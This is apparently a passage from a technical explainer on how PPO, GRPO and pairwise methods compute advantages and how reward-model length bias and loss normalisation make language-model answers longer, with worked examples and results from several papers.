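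$$A(x,y)=R(x,y)-V(x)$$

Training raises or lowers an answer's probability in proportion to its advantage. PPO removes the incentive to move a probability further in the same direction once it has changed by more than a set fraction, such as 20%, from its value when the policy generated the answer. Full implementations make these calculations for each token.

GRPO replaces the prediction with the average reward of a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

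$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

If four answers score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, their mean is 0.55 and their standard deviation is 0.25, so their advantages are 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. If the other three answers had scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the answer with 0.6 would have had an advantage of −1.6. Training can therefore make an answer with the same score more or less likely, depending on the other scores in the group.

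The numerator is also an average of reward differences:

$$R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)=\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}(R_i-R_j)$$

So GRPO scores answers individually but learns from graded comparisons between them. The basic update behind PPO can also be written in terms of the reward differences between pairs of answers if $V(x)$ is exactly the policy's average reward, as Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) show in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*.

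Dividing by the standard deviation discards some of the information in the scores. In a group of two, the better answer always gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, however large the gap between their scores. These advantages carry the same information as a binary preference. Larger groups preserve the relative spacing of scores within a prompt, but not how large the gaps are compared with those for other prompts.

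This can bring back the length bias of the earlier 80/20 example. Suppose long answers score 0.1 higher than short ones on 80% of prompts and 0.4 lower on the other 20%, and each group of answers is half long and half short. After division by the group's standard deviation, long answers have an advantage of 1 on the 80% and −1 on the 20%, for an average of 0.6. The average would be zero without the division.

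### How a reward model's length bias reaches the policy

Subtracting an average does not remove length bias from the scores, because the average is the same for every answer to a prompt. If a reward model adds 0.1 for every 100 tokens, the longer of two equally good answers still has the higher advantage. Once the policy writes longer answers, the average rises, but the longest of the new answers still score above it.

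The KL penalty limits this growth. If the reference policy's answer lengths are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$ and unrelated to quality, a bonus of $k$ per token makes the optimal policy's answers longer by

$$\frac{k\,s^2}{\beta}$$

With the bonus above ($k=0.001$), a standard deviation of 100 tokens and $\beta=0.05$, the increase is 200 tokens. Halving $\beta$ doubles the increase. PPO experiments by Singhal and colleagues showed the same kind of growth.

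In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) used PPO, with and without the penalty, to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. The average summary length was 51 with the penalty ($\beta=0.05$) and 220 without it ($\beta=0$); they do not state the unit. GPT-4 preferred the summaries from the model trained with the penalty, by 58% to 42%.

A stronger penalty limits length but also holds back improvements unrelated to length. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that larger values of $\beta$ kept answers from growing too long but lowered the policy's win rate. They also tried other PPO settings, including tighter limits on changes in probability and a cap on the reward. Some helped, but they found no simple rule for choosing the settings together.

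### Repairing the reward model

Shen and colleagues tried to separate length from quality by training two reward models together, a main model with 7 billion parameters and a smaller one with 560 million. They added random noise to the smaller model's input to obscure the meaning of the text, so that this model would learn mainly crude features such as length. During training, the two models' outputs jointly predicted the human preference, which weakened the main model's training signal for features the smaller one already captured. PPO then used only the main model's scores.

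The table gives average answer lengths on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues for policies built from three models. The unit of length is again unstated. The last two columns show the Spearman correlation between reward and length.

| Model | Before PPO | PPO, ordinary reward | PPO, repaired reward | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 502 | 513 | 507 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
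| LLaMA | 468 | 503 | 485 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Alpaca | 513 | 689 | 586 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

For Alpaca, the repair removed 59% of the increase in length. Human annotators preferred the new policy to the one trained with ordinary PPO in 57% of comparisons, counting ties as half. PPO with only the small model's scores produced answers of length 684, about as long as those produced with the ordinary reward model.

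The correlations between reward and length poorly predicted how much answers would grow. Alpaca had the lowest correlation under ordinary training but by far the largest increase in length. A correlation measures how consistently reward rises with length, but not how much reward a longer answer gains or how easily the policy can write one.

The ODIN reward model has two outputs, one for quality and one for length. During training, their sum has to predict the human preferences. Additional loss terms push the quality output's correlation with length towards zero and the length output's correlation towards one. Developers then discard the length output and train the policy on the quality output.

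Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained this model on human comparisons from the OpenAssistant dataset. On the test set, length bias nearly disappeared as measured by the rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's tau), which fell from 0.422 to 0.008. Accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

When people preferred the longer answer, ODIN scored it higher in 82.4% of pairs, compared with 86.8% for the ordinary reward model. When people preferred the shorter answer, ODIN scored it higher in 45.4% of pairs, compared with 39.3% for the ordinary model. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, so these figures imply that ODIN scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of all pairs, compared with about 78% for the ordinary model.

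The bias probably remains because Chen, Zhu and colleagues computed the correlation over batches that mix many prompts, while each pair contains two answers to the same prompt. The same mismatch limits ArmoRM's verbosity correction. The remaining bias matters for PPO and GRPO, which also compare an answer with others to the same prompt.

The repair still led to better policies. Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the reward of the answer the policy gives when it always picks the most probable next token. They plotted each policy's win rate against its average answer length. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, the best ODIN policies did better than the best policies trained with the ordinary reward model, even though the ordinary model's policies had more tuning and could use a length penalty.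 Eight students who compared answers from policies of similar average length also preferred ODIN's. Comparing policies at the same length is a good way to detect better content, but it does not measure how much growth in length the repair prevents.

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use a stricter condition than zero correlation. They sort answers into bins by length and penalise the reward model if the distribution of its scores differs between bins. This penalty can detect patterns that a correlation misses, such as a preference for medium-length answers.

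Policies based on Llama 3 8B were trained with PPO, using reward models trained with different strengths of the penalty. These policies generally had higher win rates than policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. In a separate test, each reward model ranked 50 answers to each prompt, and the models trained with a stronger penalty ranked shorter answers higher. This test is more relevant to policy training than a correlation across prompts because it compares answers to the same prompt.

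Wang and colleagues acknowledge that equal score distributions are necessary but not sufficient for a reward that ignores length. They also tested applying the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers, which lets longer answers score higher on average if people prefer them more often. This preserves useful detail but also any length bias in the labels.

### When the reward is only for correctness

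With verified rewards, a program scores each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The reward does not depend on length, yet answers often grow longer during training. A prominent example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO directly from a base model. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1-Zero with its base model on 500 mathematics questions. The table gives their average answer lengths in characters.

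| Answers | Base model | R1-Zero | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Incorrect | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

Longer reasoning can help a model find the right answer, so much of this growth may be useful. But Liu and colleagues argue that some of it comes from a flaw in GRPO's loss, which averages over the tokens of each answer before averaging over the group. Each token's weight is therefore the answer's advantage divided by its length:

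$$\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}$$

Suppose two wrong answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, both have an advantage of −1. Dividing by length gives each token a weight of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one. Training lowers the probability of both answers, but the push on each token is ten times weaker in the long one, which favours longer wrong answers. It also favours shorter correct answers, because their tokens get a stronger push upwards. The effect on wrong answers is the reverse of the one intended in SimPO, where dividing by length is meant to remove an advantage for long answers.

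Several other papers support parts of this account. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives that a positive advantage in GRPO encourages the policy to stop earlier. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a related fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when trained on both correct and incorrect answers than when trained only on correct ones. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025), difficult training questions push GRPO towards longer answers because the model answers those questions wrong more often.

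But wrong answers alone cannot make GRPO's answers longer. If every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards are equal, so the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. If long and short answers are equally likely to be correct, the stronger push against short wrong answers cancels the stronger push towards short correct ones, so average length doesn't change.

Dividing by length can then reverse the direction of training. For example, suppose a group contains the following three answers, and the policy gives each a probability of one third and can adjust each probability separately.

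| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Advantage divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 100 tokens | 0 | −0.71 | −0.0071 |
| Correct, 400 tokens | 1 | 1.41 | 0.0035 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0 | −0.71 | −0.0007 |

The average length is 500 tokens. Without the division, both wrong answers lose probability equally, so the average falls towards 400. With the division, the short wrong answer loses so much probability that both other answers gain, including the wrong answer of 1,000 tokens, and the average rises. The rise is temporary because the policy eventually settles on the correct answer either way, but on hard questions training may end long before that.

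The measured lengths do not show how much this matters. If the division were the main reason R1-Zero's answers grew, wrong answers should have grown more than correct ones, but both became about eight times as long. The comparison is rough because R1-Zero solved many questions that the base model got wrong, so the correct and wrong answers come from different sets of questions before and after training. Liu and colleagues suspect that wrong answers are longer than correct ones because harder questions need more reasoning.

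Their own training experiment is better evidence. They removed the divisions by length and by standard deviation from GRPO and named the result Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"). They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics questions with each version. At first, answers grew longer as the reward rose in both cases. With GRPO, they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, while with Dr. GRPO they grew much less. On five mathematics benchmarks, wrong answers were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO.

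This suggests that some of the growth was useful and some came from the loss. Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, so the experiment does not show which one caused the latter. Dividing by the standard deviation could also affect length, because it gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always gets right or wrong.

Liu and colleagues also found GRPO's division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, although PPO's published objective does not contain it. Some of the length growth that other researchers observed with PPO could therefore come from this division.

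Later papers disagree about how serious the problem is. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias has little effect in GRPO, because correct and incorrect answers roughly balance, but matters more in GSPO, a variant that limits changes in the probability of whole answers instead of single tokens. *λ-GRPO* (2025) describes Dr. GRPO and DAPO, which gives every token in the group equal weight, as only partial solutions. These disputes are about how the loss spreads an answer's advantage over its tokens, not about scores versus preferences. The way the loss does this can affect length even when the reward is perfectly accurate.

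### The case for comparisons in online training

PPO does not handle well the arbitrary constant that a Bradley–Terry reward model can add to all its scores for a prompt. Suppose one model scores two answers 0.9 and 0.2, and an equivalent model scores them 5.9 and 5.2. If the value network initially predicts 0.5 for this prompt, the advantages are 0.4 and −0.3 with the first model and 5.4 and 4.7 with the second. With the second model, PPO therefore begins by increasing the probability of the worse answer almost as strongly as that of the better one.

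Wu and colleagues prove that PPO can make different updates for two reward models that differ only by a constant for each prompt, even when the value network starts out the same. DPO and their own method, pairwise PPO (P3O), make identical updates for both. P3O draws two answers to each prompt from the policy and weights its update by the difference between their rewards, so the constant cancels and the method needs no value network. The constant doesn't affect GRPO's updates either, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward.

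In the basic form of PPO, the constant only adds noise. If the same number $c$ is added to the advantage of every answer, the pushes cancel on average, because probabilities must sum to one. This is no longer true in implementations that divide by length. The extra push is then

$$c\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\right]$$

which favours short answers if $c$ is positive and long ones if it is negative. A value network that predicts too high a reward could thus make answers longer even if the reward model has no length bias. This follows from the formula, but how large the effect is in practice is unknown, and it should shrink as the value network learns the constant.

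Wu and colleagues tested P3O on summarizing Reddit posts and on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues, with policies of up to 6 billion parameters. On the dialogues, GPT-4 rated P3O's answers above PPO's in 57.0% of comparisons. This supports training on reward differences, but it isn't evidence for training on binary labels, because P3O uses the size of the difference and binary labels don't record it.

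An online version of DPO, which used the same reward model to label fresh pairs, reached a slightly higher average reward than P3O but moved further from the starting policy. DPO won 49.5% of comparisons with P3O when the reward model judged them, and 45.4% when GPT-4 did. DPO discards the size of the reward gap between two answers, which may have contributed to these results, although the two methods also weight their updates differently. The main results cover reward, KL divergence and win rates, so they do not show whether DPO's answers were also longer.

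### Scores and comparisons on open-ended tasks

Newer work on long-form writing uses both kinds of reward. *Writing-RL* (2025) argues that scores for single answers are noisy and do not distinguish well between good ones. It therefore rewards the policy by comparing each answer with a fixed, high-quality reference rather than with the policy's other answers.

*Tournament-GRPO* (2026) includes a closer comparison of the two signals among its baselines. In one baseline, a judge scores each answer separately, while in another it compares all the answers to a prompt in pairs and each answer's reward is its win rate. Both train with GRPO, so the main difference is the source of the reward. Measuring the length and quality of both policies' answers would directly test whether comparisons increase length bias in online training.

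The earlier 80/20 example gives one reason why GRPO would favour long answers when it trains on win rates but not when it trains on scores. If a large group in that example contains short, useful long and rambling long answers, the long and short answers have the same average score, but the long ones win more comparisons. This reasoning depends on the judge's comparisons agreeing with its scores, and experiments by Tripathi and colleagues show that they often do not when style varies.

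Some developers add a separate length reward to absolute scores or pairwise preferences. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) trains with GRPO on the scores of a writing reward model, and a second model rewards answers of suitable length. The paper puts the two rewards on a common scale so that length does not outweigh quality. *UniCreative* (2026) adds a length term to the verdicts of a judge that compares each answer with a baseline answer. It reports that without length control, policies tend to write too little for long stories and too much for short texts. Some prompts therefore need a correction toward longer answers and others toward shorter ones, so a fixed penalty per token would make the long stories worse.
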